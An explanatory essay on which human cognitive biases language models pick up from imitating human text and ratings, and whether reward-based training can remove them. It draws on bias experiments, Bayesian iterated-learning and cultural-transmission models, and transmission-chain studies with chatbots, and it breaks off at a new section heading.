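# Which human biases language models inherit, and which they can lose by learning from more than imitation

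## What is an inherited bias, and how can one tell that a model has lost it?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

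Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar pull. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice form and preceded each with a sentence about a slot machine. For a question whose true answer is 27 days, the slot machine showed either 15 or 49. Compared with a version that had a row of X's in place of the number, low numbers lowered the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by about 11% of the range of options, and high numbers raised it by about 13%. Llama-3.1-8B's answers shifted in the same directions by about 4%.

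A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer, or a systematic departure from a stated norm such as probability theory. Anchoring is a bias of the first kind. An estimate should depend only on information about the quantity being estimated, but an irrelevant number spun on a wheel of fortune can shift it. Errors that scatter evenly around the right answer are not systematic, so they count as noise rather than bias.

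Base-rate neglect fits the second half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* retells a problem of Kahneman and Tversky's in which 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at 0.8. By Bayes' rule it is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 12/29, or about 0.41, because Green cabs are so common that a witness who errs one time in five will mistake many of them for Blue.

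### What each kind of training learns from

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage has its own signal, which decides what outputs become more likely.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the token the author wrote more probable. If the author misjudged a probability, the misjudgement is treated as the right answer. Supervised finetuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of demonstrations, typically requests paired with good replies written by people or other models. Both stages are imitation, because the model does well by reproducing its examples, including their mistakes.

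Learning from human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the model no example to copy. Raters compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones the raters prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well with the second model, so it learns from human preferences indirectly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a verifier, an automatic check such as an answer key, a test suite for code or a proof checker. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular answer. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their training this way.

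In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself and is rewarded according to the rules of the game, which determine who wins. In some versions, one copy sets tasks for another to solve, and something still has to check the solutions. In debate training, models argue against each other, and the reward is the verdict of a judge, who may be a person or another model. Training therefore rewards anything that sways the judge, whether or not it is a good argument.

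For language models, all of the later methods normally start from a pretrained model, which already has biases from its training text. Training with a reward then discourages a bias only where the bias lowers the reward.

### Three sources of error

An inherited bias is an error that a model picks up from human text or human ratings. Errors can also come from the model's own objective and architecture, but those are not inherited. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, consider both human sources likely, since models learn from data people created and then from feedback people gave.

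Sensitivity to the order of answer options is a common example of an error that originates in the model. A model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when an experimenter shuffles the options, even though their content stays the same. Test designers treat this as a nuisance and try to average it out. Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests, and Owusu and colleagues averaged over 20 random orders per question.

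A model can make the same error as humans without having inherited it from them. A model that copied numbers from its prompt too readily would appear to have an anchoring bias even if no human writer had ever shown one. Researchers can test for inheritance by changing the suspected source of a bias and holding everything else fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports such a comparison and identifies pretraining as the main cause of the biases it measured, ahead of finetuning data and chance variation in training. Some doubt remains about whether those biases came from human text, because pretraining also involves a particular objective and architecture.

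### The paired test

Experimenters usually measure a bias by giving a model two versions of the same question. The control version is neutral, and the treated version adds only a feature that should not affect the answer. In one of Malberg and colleagues' tests, a marketing manager must choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treated version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Neither version has a correct answer, and the test does not need one, because it measures the difference between the two replies. *CogBias* (2026) describes a benchmark that also compares paired versions but uses only tasks with computable answers, so it can measure mistakes as well as differences between replies.

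Psychologists test people in much the same way. One procedure in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* takes a person's estimate before and after they see an anchor, then calculates what fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the anchor the second one moved. People remember their first answer, which can affect their second, but a model can be given each version of the question in a fresh session, with no memory of the other.

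Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, expresses the difference as a signed bias score:

s = k × (mean treated − mean control) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, and the two means are the average option numbers the model chose over repeated runs (ten per version in Kraishan's study). The factor k is +1 if the manipulation pushes people up the scale and −1 if it pushes them down, so a positive s always means the model shifted in the same direction as people. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps s between −1 and +1 and makes results from 7-point and 11-point questions comparable.

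Suppose a model answers a question on a 7-point scale (the numbers here are invented). The treated version mentions a high figure, which would shift people's answers upwards, so k = +1. If the model averages 3.2 in the control version and 4.4 in the treated one, s = (4.4 − 3.2)/6 = +0.20, a shift of a fifth of the scale in the human direction. If the treated mean is 2.6 instead, s = −0.10, and the model has moved away from the anchor. If the treated version mentions a low figure, k = −1, and a fall from 3.2 to 2.0 also gives s = +0.20.

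The score measures sensitivity to the manipulation, not the quality of either answer. A model that scores +0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another averages zero, even though the irrelevant feature affected its answer both times. Kraishan therefore also reports the magnitude |s|, which ignores direction. But the magnitude can't be negative, so inconsistent answers raise its average instead of cancelling out. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random. Its average was 0.00 with the sign and 0.54 without it, and the unsigned average was higher than that of any of the 20 real models.

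Scores from different benchmarks also need to be compared with care. In its usual form, Malberg and colleagues' measure divides the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan's formula divides it by n − 1. A move between options 1 and 2 therefore scores 0.50 on the first measure and a move between options 6 and 7 scores 0.14, but both score 0.17 on the second.

### What a drop in human-like answers can hide

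A model that makes a classic human mistake less often than an older model did may have lost the bias, meaning that the irrelevant feature no longer moves its answers in either direction, on new questions as well as famous ones. This is hard to establish. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions along with anchors, which were numbers from an unrelated random-number generator, set at one and a half times the true value or at the true value divided by one and a half. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved, while those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B moved almost in proportion to the anchor. But screening had already shown that GPT-6.1 Sol knew too many of the true values for the test to be very informative about it. People can also resist an anchor when they know a quantity well, so finding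 no effect on familiar facts is weak evidence that a model has lost the bias.

The bias may instead have reversed. The framing effect is the human tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains rather than losses. Kraishan found that all seven models in the study shifted in the opposite direction from people. These models would pass a test that looked only for the human error, even though their answers still depended on the wording.

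A third possibility is that the model recognises the test. In the Linda problem, one of the best known in psychology, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice. They tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) explains that this is an error because two things cannot both be true more often than one of them is. The problem and its solution appear in many books and web pages, so a model can answer correctly from memory. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, compared classic probability paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the same structure. Models were nearly perfect on almost all the classics, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The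 true gap may be larger, because some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the disguise. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, took a similar precaution by testing anchoring with alternative questions and anchor pairs.

The model may instead have replaced the human error with a different one. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference. Avena and colleagues wrote a variant with a car and two sheep, in which the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

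Staying is now the right choice. If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car (also 1/3), the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. Several models answered "switch", avoiding the usual human mistake but applying the correct solution to a different problem. Counting only human-like errors would make this look like progress, so a paired test is more informative when its questions also have known answers.

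### When a bias is worth keeping

Researchers have long objected to treating every catalogued bias as a defect. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the mental shortcuts behind these errors "highly economical and usually effective". Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, in *Adaptive rationality*, go further and sort the evidence for human biases into useful heuristics, error-management effects (leaning towards the less harmful of two mistakes, as a smoke alarm does) and artefacts of the experiments.

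Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) worked out the objection in detail for anchoring in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They treat an estimate as a series of adjustments away from a starting value, each of which takes time. A person who balances time against accuracy will stop adjusting before reaching the best possible estimate, so the answer will stay somewhat too close to the starting value. In two experiments, they confirmed that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high.

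One of Tversky and Kahneman's own demonstrations fits this account. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Estimating from the first few multiplications is sensible with only five seconds, but that defence mostly doesn't apply to a language model that can write out the whole multiplication.

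When information is limited, extra computation does not supply the missing facts, and a biased rule can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In statistics, the "bias" of an estimation rule is how far its average estimate is from the true value. The rule's expected squared error is its bias squared, plus its variance (how much its estimates change from one sample to the next), plus noise that no rule can remove. In an invented example that ignores noise, a rule with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 has an error of 13, while an unbiased rule with a variance of 25 has an error of 25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which simple rules of thumb predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, particularly when there was little data. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued on such grounds that Kahneman and Tversky's tradition wrongly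 counts all biases as errors. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the dispute was about terminology. Some critics also hold that the "correct" answer to the cab problem, 0.41, depends on an unstated theory of witness testimony.

The objection applies to some of the tests for language models. When somebody asks in ordinary conversation whether a quantity is above 87, the number is often a clue, and Lieder and colleagues point out that it can be rational to treat it as one. A model could reasonably read the 87% in the marketing manager's question that way, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Jhang addresses this by presenting the same numbers both as the output of a random-number generator and as figures from a reliable reference source, then subtracting the effect of the first from the effect of the second. A model that ignored the numbers in both cases would have no anchoring bias by the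 usual measure, but it would also be ignoring good evidence on questions it could not answer from memory.

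## Why do errors persist when learners copy one another?

Language models can inherit an error from human text only if people kept making it. Many errors of judgement are old, and each generation could in principle have corrected them. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how beliefs and practices change as people pass them on, have built mathematical models that help explain why such errors often persist. Much of their vocabulary goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

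The baseline in these models is unbiased copying, in which each learner copies a random member of the population. If 30% of people hold a mistaken belief, about 30% of learners pick it up, so the error becomes more or less common only by chance.

Real learners are selective about what and whom they copy. Content bias is a tendency to remember, prefer or pass on some kinds of content over others. In the cab problem, "the witness is right 80% of the time, so the answer is 80%" is easier to remember than a calculation with Bayes' rule, which may be enough to keep people repeating it. Prestige bias is a preference for copying people of high status, which leads learners to copy their mistakes along with their skills. Conformist transmission is a tendency to copy the majority more often than random copying would.

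In guided variation, a learner changes what they copied in light of their own experience and passes on the changed version. This can correct an error, but if most people make the same mistake when they think a problem through alone, they will keep reintroducing it.

### A chain of learners drifts towards what they already expect

Iterated learning is a model of transmission in which each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's output and then produces output for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed the case where learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each possible rule before seeing any data. The prior covers anything that makes a rule easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and experience of other subjects, so it need not be innate. The learner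 combines the prior with the data to get a posterior, the probability of each rule given the data. They then sample from the posterior, which means picking a rule at random in proportion to its posterior probability.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows longer, the probability that its latest learner holds a given rule converges to the prior probability of that rule, regardless of which rule the chain began with.

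If learners at some point in the chain hold each rule h with its prior probability P(h), the data d they produce have the probabilities P(d) that the next learner's prior implies. That learner picks rule h with probability equal to the sum, over all possible data, of P(h|d)P(d). By Bayes' rule, this equals the sum of P(d|h)P(h), which is P(h) because the probabilities of all the data a rule can produce add up to 1. So the next learner also holds each rule with its prior probability. By a standard theorem about such chains, the probabilities of the rules converge to the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually get from any rule to any other and the chain does not simply alternate between rules.

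An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. There are two rules, one right and one wrong, and every learner's prior gives the wrong rule a probability of 0.9. Each learner sees one observation, which fits the teacher's rule with probability 0.8 and the other rule with probability 0.2. Many chains of learners run side by side, and all of them start with the right rule.

When the observation fits the right rule, the learner's posterior for the wrong rule is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.692. When it fits the wrong rule, the posterior is (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973. A learner with a correct teacher therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.692 + 0.2 × 0.973 = 0.748, so about 75% of learners are wrong after one generation. A learner with a mistaken teacher ends up wrong with probability 0.917. After two generations the share of wrong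 learners is 0.748 × 0.917 + 0.252 × 0.748, or about 0.87, and it eventually settles at 0.90, the learners' prior for the wrong rule. The error persists even though every learner reasons soundly, because each has only one observation to set against the same strong expectation.

Giving every learner more data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner sees ten observations instead of one, 7% are wrong after one generation and about half after ten, but the share still approaches 90%. Chazelle and Wang (2016) showed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain can keep its original rule indefinitely if later learners get more data than earlier ones. The amount can grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain.

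In an experiment by Griffiths and others, the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and tried to reproduce them from memory. The next participant did the same with the points the first had produced. After nine rounds, the points lay along a rising line. People seem to expect two quantities to increase together, and repeated copying brought out that expectation even though the original data contradicted it.

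### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior, each learn from one teacher, know how teachers produce their data, and sample from their posterior. Changing any of these assumptions can make a shared error more common than the prior alone would.

If learners always choose the most probable rule instead of sampling, everyone in the example above is wrong after one generation and stays wrong, because the wrong rule has a posterior of at least 0.692 whatever the learner sees. Even a slight preference for one rule can have a large effect on such learners. If half of all observations fit both rules equally well and 5% of the rest are misleading, learners choose the favoured rule about 95% of the time in the long run, according to Griffiths and Kalish's formula, whether its prior is 0.51 or 0.94.

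In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulated a jury whose members vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. Every juror leans towards the plaintiff with probability 0.60. They have all heard the same evidence, but each mistakenly treats the previous vote as new information, which raises the probability of a vote for the plaintiff to 0.67. Navarro and colleagues also mixed learners with strong and weak biases in one chain. The strongly biased learners had the most influence because they changed their minds least. On average, the learners' priors implied that 38% of sentences would follow a grammatical rule, but the chain settled at 27%.

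### Copying the majority

Most people learn from more than one teacher. In Smith (2009), *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, each learner gave one of two rules a prior probability of 0.6 and then saw three observations, each with a 5% chance of error. When all three observations came from a single teacher, the share of learners with the favoured rule settled at 60%, matching the prior. When each observation came from a different teacher and the two rules started out equally common, that share reached 98%. If the favoured rule's share started below about 45% in these populations with several teachers per learner, the other rule became dominant despite the prior.

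Errors persist because a learner who has to settle on one rule overreacts to a small majority. If two observations support one rule and one supports the other, the first rule is 19 times as likely as the second, before accounting for the prior. Smith points out that this amounts to conformist transmission.

Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity gives each learner three randomly chosen people to copy. Acerbi and de Courson, in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, set it out as follows. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If they split two to one, the learner adopts the majority's belief with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity and runs from 0 to 1. If p is the share of people who hold a belief, the share in the next generation is:

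p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D = 0, the correct share p stays the same. With D = 1, learners always follow the majority of the three people they learn from, so a correct share of 0.6 rises to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.648, while a share of 0.4 falls to 0.352. Conformity therefore raises the correct share only when most people are already correct, which by definition is not the case for a widely shared bias.

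Copying the majority can still be a good habit overall. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, trace its logic to the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a majority is more reliable than an individual if people judge independently and are each right more than half the time. In their models, conformity does well when the best behaviour differs from place to place, because newcomers can learn what works locally by doing what most of their neighbours do. It does less well when the environment changes over time, since the majority may be following outdated practices.

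Acerbi and de Courson also added a content preference by making a fraction α of people switch to a favoured belief at each step. With full conformity and α above 1/8, the favoured belief always took over. With a smaller α, it could remain rare if it started rare. At α = 0.05, for example, their model implies that an appealing mistake will take over if more than about 44% of people hold it at the start, but otherwise settle at about 6%. Prestige bias did not keep the favoured belief rare. The prestigious people in the model were no more likely than others to hold it at the start, and copying them more only made it take over faster.

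### Faithful copying or reconstruction?

Researchers disagree about why traditions last. Some argue that people copy each other faithfully enough to preserve a practice, and that conformity corrects the errors. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argue that people usually reconstruct an idea from what they saw or heard rather than copy it exactly, and that many reconstruct it in a similar way because human minds are alike. Sperber calls this pull towards certain versions of an idea "attraction".

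Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002 with a model in which social influence decided which version of a belief prevailed, even though individuals were biased towards particular versions. Claidière and Sperber answered in 2007 that this result depended on social influence always favouring one of those versions. When they let social influence favour a different version, the stronger of the two biases decided the outcome. Acerbi and de Courson argue that social influence should not favour any fixed version, since majorities and prestigious people can hold any belief. On that assumption, weak individual preferences usually decide the outcome, except when a rare belief faces a conformist majority.

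Experiments haven't settled how faithfully learners must copy for a group to improve a technique over generations. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reviews studies in which learners saw the finished product but not how someone made it. In some of these studies groups still improved the technique, and in others they didn't. In studies of stone toolmaking, learners failed to preserve the technique even when they watched the maker, and they may have needed teaching through gestures or speech.

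If people copy faithfully, a correction that reaches enough of them should last, but if they reconstruct what they learn, the error will return whenever the correct version is harder to remember or less intuitive. Each account can be true of some beliefs. It is hard to explain by faithful copying why the falling line turned into a rising one, and hard to explain an arbitrary convention, such as a greeting, by reconstruction.

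### Rogers' paradox and the critical social learner

The models so far leave out the harm of being wrong. Including it may not eliminate errors, even though people with mistaken beliefs would do worse and others would have reason to stop copying them. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a case in which copying spreads without making the population any better off.

Rogers' model has individual learners, who lose some fitness to find out for themselves what works, and social learners, who copy a random person from the previous generation without this loss. Occasionally the environment changes and all previously correct behaviour becomes wrong. *Model 18*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through an example. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1, and correct behaviour adds 1. Individual learning lowers fitness by 0.2 and succeeds half the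 time, so individual learners have an average fitness of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability 0.9.

A lone copier among individual learners has an average fitness of 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and fewer people are left to find out what works after a change. The advantage disappears when about 83% of the population are copiers and both types have a fitness of 1.3. The population is then no fitter than it was before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The share of people behaving correctly also falls, from half in the original population to one third with 83% copiers under the model's equations. These extra errors exactly cancel the fitness gained from doing less individual learning.

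Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a solution in which learners copy first, check the result, and learn alone if it fails the check. In *Model 18*'s simulation, these critical social learners almost entirely replace the other two types. With the same numbers as before, a population of only critical social learners behaves correctly about 91% of the time in the long run. Its members spend effort on individual learning only when copying has failed, and others can then copy their successes.

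Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning stops being stable if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment changes very often, or if copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (2009), Rendell, Fogarty and Laland simulated learners on a grid who could copy their neighbours, and found that plain copying beat critical social learning in some conditions. In some of their simulations, copying spread even though it made the population less fit than individual learners would have been.

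All of these results depend on learners being able to tell when a copied behaviour has failed. In Rendell and colleagues' model, learners know that a behaviour doesn't suit the environment even before they know what would. This is plausible for eating a poisonous mushroom, which makes people ill, but much less so for a small misjudgement of probability, whose harm is spread over many decisions and hard to distinguish from bad luck. Critical social learners who can't detect an error they have copied will keep it, just as pure copiers would.

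### Adding a check to the chain

The two-rule illustration can include a check. Suppose that after each learner picks a rule, a check catches those who are wrong with probability v and gives them the right rule before they teach anyone. If x is the share of teachers who are wrong, the share of wrong learners after the check is:

x' = (1 − v)(0.748 + 0.168x)

The chance that a learner is wrong with a correct teacher is 0.748, and 0.168 is how much that chance rises if the teacher is mistaken. Setting x' equal to x gives the long-run share. The table shows the share of learners who are wrong under different conditions, again with invented numbers.

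| Condition | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation, no check | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten observations, no check | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One observation, check with v = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One observation, check with v = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One observation, checker shares the error | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

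A checker who makes the same error accepts the wrong rule, so v is effectively zero and the share of learners with the wrong rule stays at 0.90. If this checker also "corrected" half of the learners who were right, that share would rise to about 0.95.

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, ran a similar test on people, who designed virtual arrowheads by adjusting length and width and were scored on each design. Each person briefly saw the previous person's design, redrew it from memory, and then tried four variations, seeing the score for each. A separate group of 250 people only redrew the designs, which showed what kind of arrowhead people drifted towards without feedback. The other 1,000 worked in four environments that differed only in which design scored best.

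The average score was 950 where the best design was closest to the one people drifted towards, and 856 where it was furthest away. Scores stopped improving after the third of ten generations. Thompson and Griffiths had predicted that chains would settle on a compromise:

long-run design = μ + β(θ* − μ)

Here μ is the design people drift towards, θ* is the best design, and β runs from 0 (only the bias matters) to 1 (only the score matters). They estimated β at about a third for both length and width, so designs ended only about a third of the way from the intuitive arrowhead to the best one. Everyone received accurate feedback, but four attempts were too few to undo the distortion from each new person's memory.

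### What this predicts for language models

Experimenters have run transmission chains with language models in place of people, but pretraining one model on the writing of millions of authors is closer to a single step with an enormous amount of data. In the illustration, 93% of learners with ten observations were still right after one step, and a language model sees far more than ten examples of most common patterns of reasoning. For those patterns, the model's prior should therefore matter little compared with what the authors wrote.

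Language models pick up human errors from their training data, whereas the errors in Griffiths and Kalish's chain of learners come from the learners' own prior expectations. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem suggests that if developers trained a long series of models, each only on the output of the one before, the series would drift towards the models' own expectations, which may not match human ones.

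Smith's result on multiple teachers may not apply to language models either. The learners in that study had to settle on a single rule, and Smith notes that learners who knew their data came from different people might behave differently. A language model can learn that statisticians and novelists write about probability in different ways, and continue a text in whichever style it began.

With those reservations, the theories predict that imitation alone will keep the errors that most authors share. Imitation may also strengthen them. If 60% of the relevant texts give the same wrong answer, a model that samples its answers in proportion to the text will be wrong about 60% of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer will always be wrong. More text won't help if its authors make the same mistake.

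Training with a verifier resembles critical social learning, since the model first learns from people and then has its answers tested. But testing can remove only errors that make an answer fail. Training against an answer key for probability problems penalises base-rate neglect whenever it leads to a wrong answer. It does not directly reduce anchoring on questions that have no agreed answer, so any improvement there would have to carry over from other tasks. If human raters make the same mistake as the model, rewarding answers they like should leave the mistake in place or make it more common.

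The illustration also suggests that a correction may not last through further imitation. With v = 0.9, the check holds the share of wrong learners at 0.08. Removing the check raises the share to 0.76 in one generation, because the learners' expectations never changed. A model that has lost a bias through reward could similarly regain it if developers later finetuned it on human text that contains the bias.

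## What happens to human biases when language models only imitate?

Researchers detect content biases in people by passing a story down a transmission chain and recording which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, were the first to show that a language model favours much the same details. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten texts from five earlier studies of people, then to shorten its own summary of each text twice more. They ran five chains per study and preregistered their predictions.

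The last column of the table gives the difference in the share of details retained, as their statistical model estimated it.

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that break them | 0.06 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 0.12 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 0.32 |
| Warnings of threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 0.52 |
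| Negative, social or biologically strange details | Other details in invented creation myths | 0.08 |

When summarizing stories, ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, as people do. In one story, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be either helping her or robbing her.

ChatGPT did not match people exactly. People in the original study passed on gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT favoured gossip. In the human chains, details that broke gender stereotypes survived better in the early steps, and stereotypical details survived better only over the whole chain. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first step.

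Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that such content is widespread in the training data because people have long preferred to repeat it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an article on methods in cultural evolution, takes the result as a sign that these biases operate in real culture as well as in the laboratory. Neither inference is based on examining the training text. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings, so the experiment can't separate the effects of imitation from those of raters' preferences.

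People also reason worse when an argument's premises are nonsense or contradict their beliefs. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same pattern in models and argues that imitating enough human language can produce it without any mechanism specific to human minds. Models may show this pattern because they directly copy people's faulty inferences.

### Where longer chains end up

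Most of the change in ChatGPT's stories came in the first summary, but other tendencies appear only after many steps. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

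To find out whether chains converge, they fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final = a + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to a/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor, borrowing Sperber's idea, and define its strength as 1 − |s|. As an invented example, suppose that a = 6 and s = 0.5 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. A text that starts at 20 falls to 16 after one chain and 14 after a second, while a text that starts at 4 rises to 8 and then 10, so both approach 12.

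Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, a value toward which the text drifted over repeated steps. The attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing. It was also stronger when the instruction left the model more freedom, as in continuing a text rather than rephrasing it. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one step but changed greatly over a whole chain, so a test of a single step would have missed the change.

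Perez and colleagues also compared two pretrained models with their finetuned versions. Finetuning moved the attractors for length and difficulty. It barely moved those for toxicity and positivity, though it strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. The researchers suggest that developers may already have removed much toxic writing from the pretraining data. If so, even a purely imitative model learns from a selection of human text, and its biases depend partly on who made the selection.

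A newer model behaves differently from the ChatGPT of 2023. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on "the important parts" of a text to the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. A 195-word news article about library renovations contained 26 pieces of information, of which 8.8 survived on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step.

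Ghafouri and Ferrara then wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point certainty scale, but after 100 steps all ten scored close to 4.4. Emotional language also faded, especially morally charged negative emotion, whereas ChatGPT had tended to keep negative content.

Ghafouri and Ferrara review research showing that people tend to make information more certain and more emotional when they retell it. Gemini instead moderated overconfident and emotional texts, which is hard to explain as a habit inherited from human retelling. Later training may have taught it a cautious tone, but the two studies also used different texts and instructions, and neither compared the same model before and after finetuning.

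### Reading a model's expectations from a chain

The models' weights stayed fixed in these experiments, so they learned nothing permanent, and each step depended only on the model and the text in its prompt. Psychologists already use such chains to measure what people expect, because a chain of Bayesian learners with the same prior converges to that prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4.

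In one task, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. The final predictions estimate GPT-4's prior for lifespans, which is the distribution it starts from before it has information about a particular person. They did the same for film earnings, baking times, the strength of causes and several other quantities, and found that GPT-4's priors resembled those of people.

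For causes and coin flips, the human results were available only as plots, so the comparison with people was by eye. The recovered priors also added little to predictions of GPT-4's other judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from a model with the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72.

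The coin task has a more serious problem. GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The predicted share of heads then became the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Most chains of these predictions ended near all heads or all tails, as people's chains do. This seems to imply a prior belief that coins are extremely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such belief would produce the same pattern. Such a model might simply predict the share of heads it has just seen. After 3 heads in 10, it predicts 30%, and the next ten flips might contain 2 heads or 5. The number keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. On average the number of heads doesn't change from one round to the next, so 30% of chains that start with 3 heads end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

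One way to check for a real prior is to vary the starting point, since a real prior would give the same final distribution each time. GPT-4o-mini failed this check on the coin task, ending where the simple copying rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, but its predictions clustered around one half. On lifespans, every model that Cui and Yu tested reached a similar distribution from any starting point. They did not test the original GPT-4, but the lifespan result looks sound and the coin result looks doubtful.

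### Training on a model's own output

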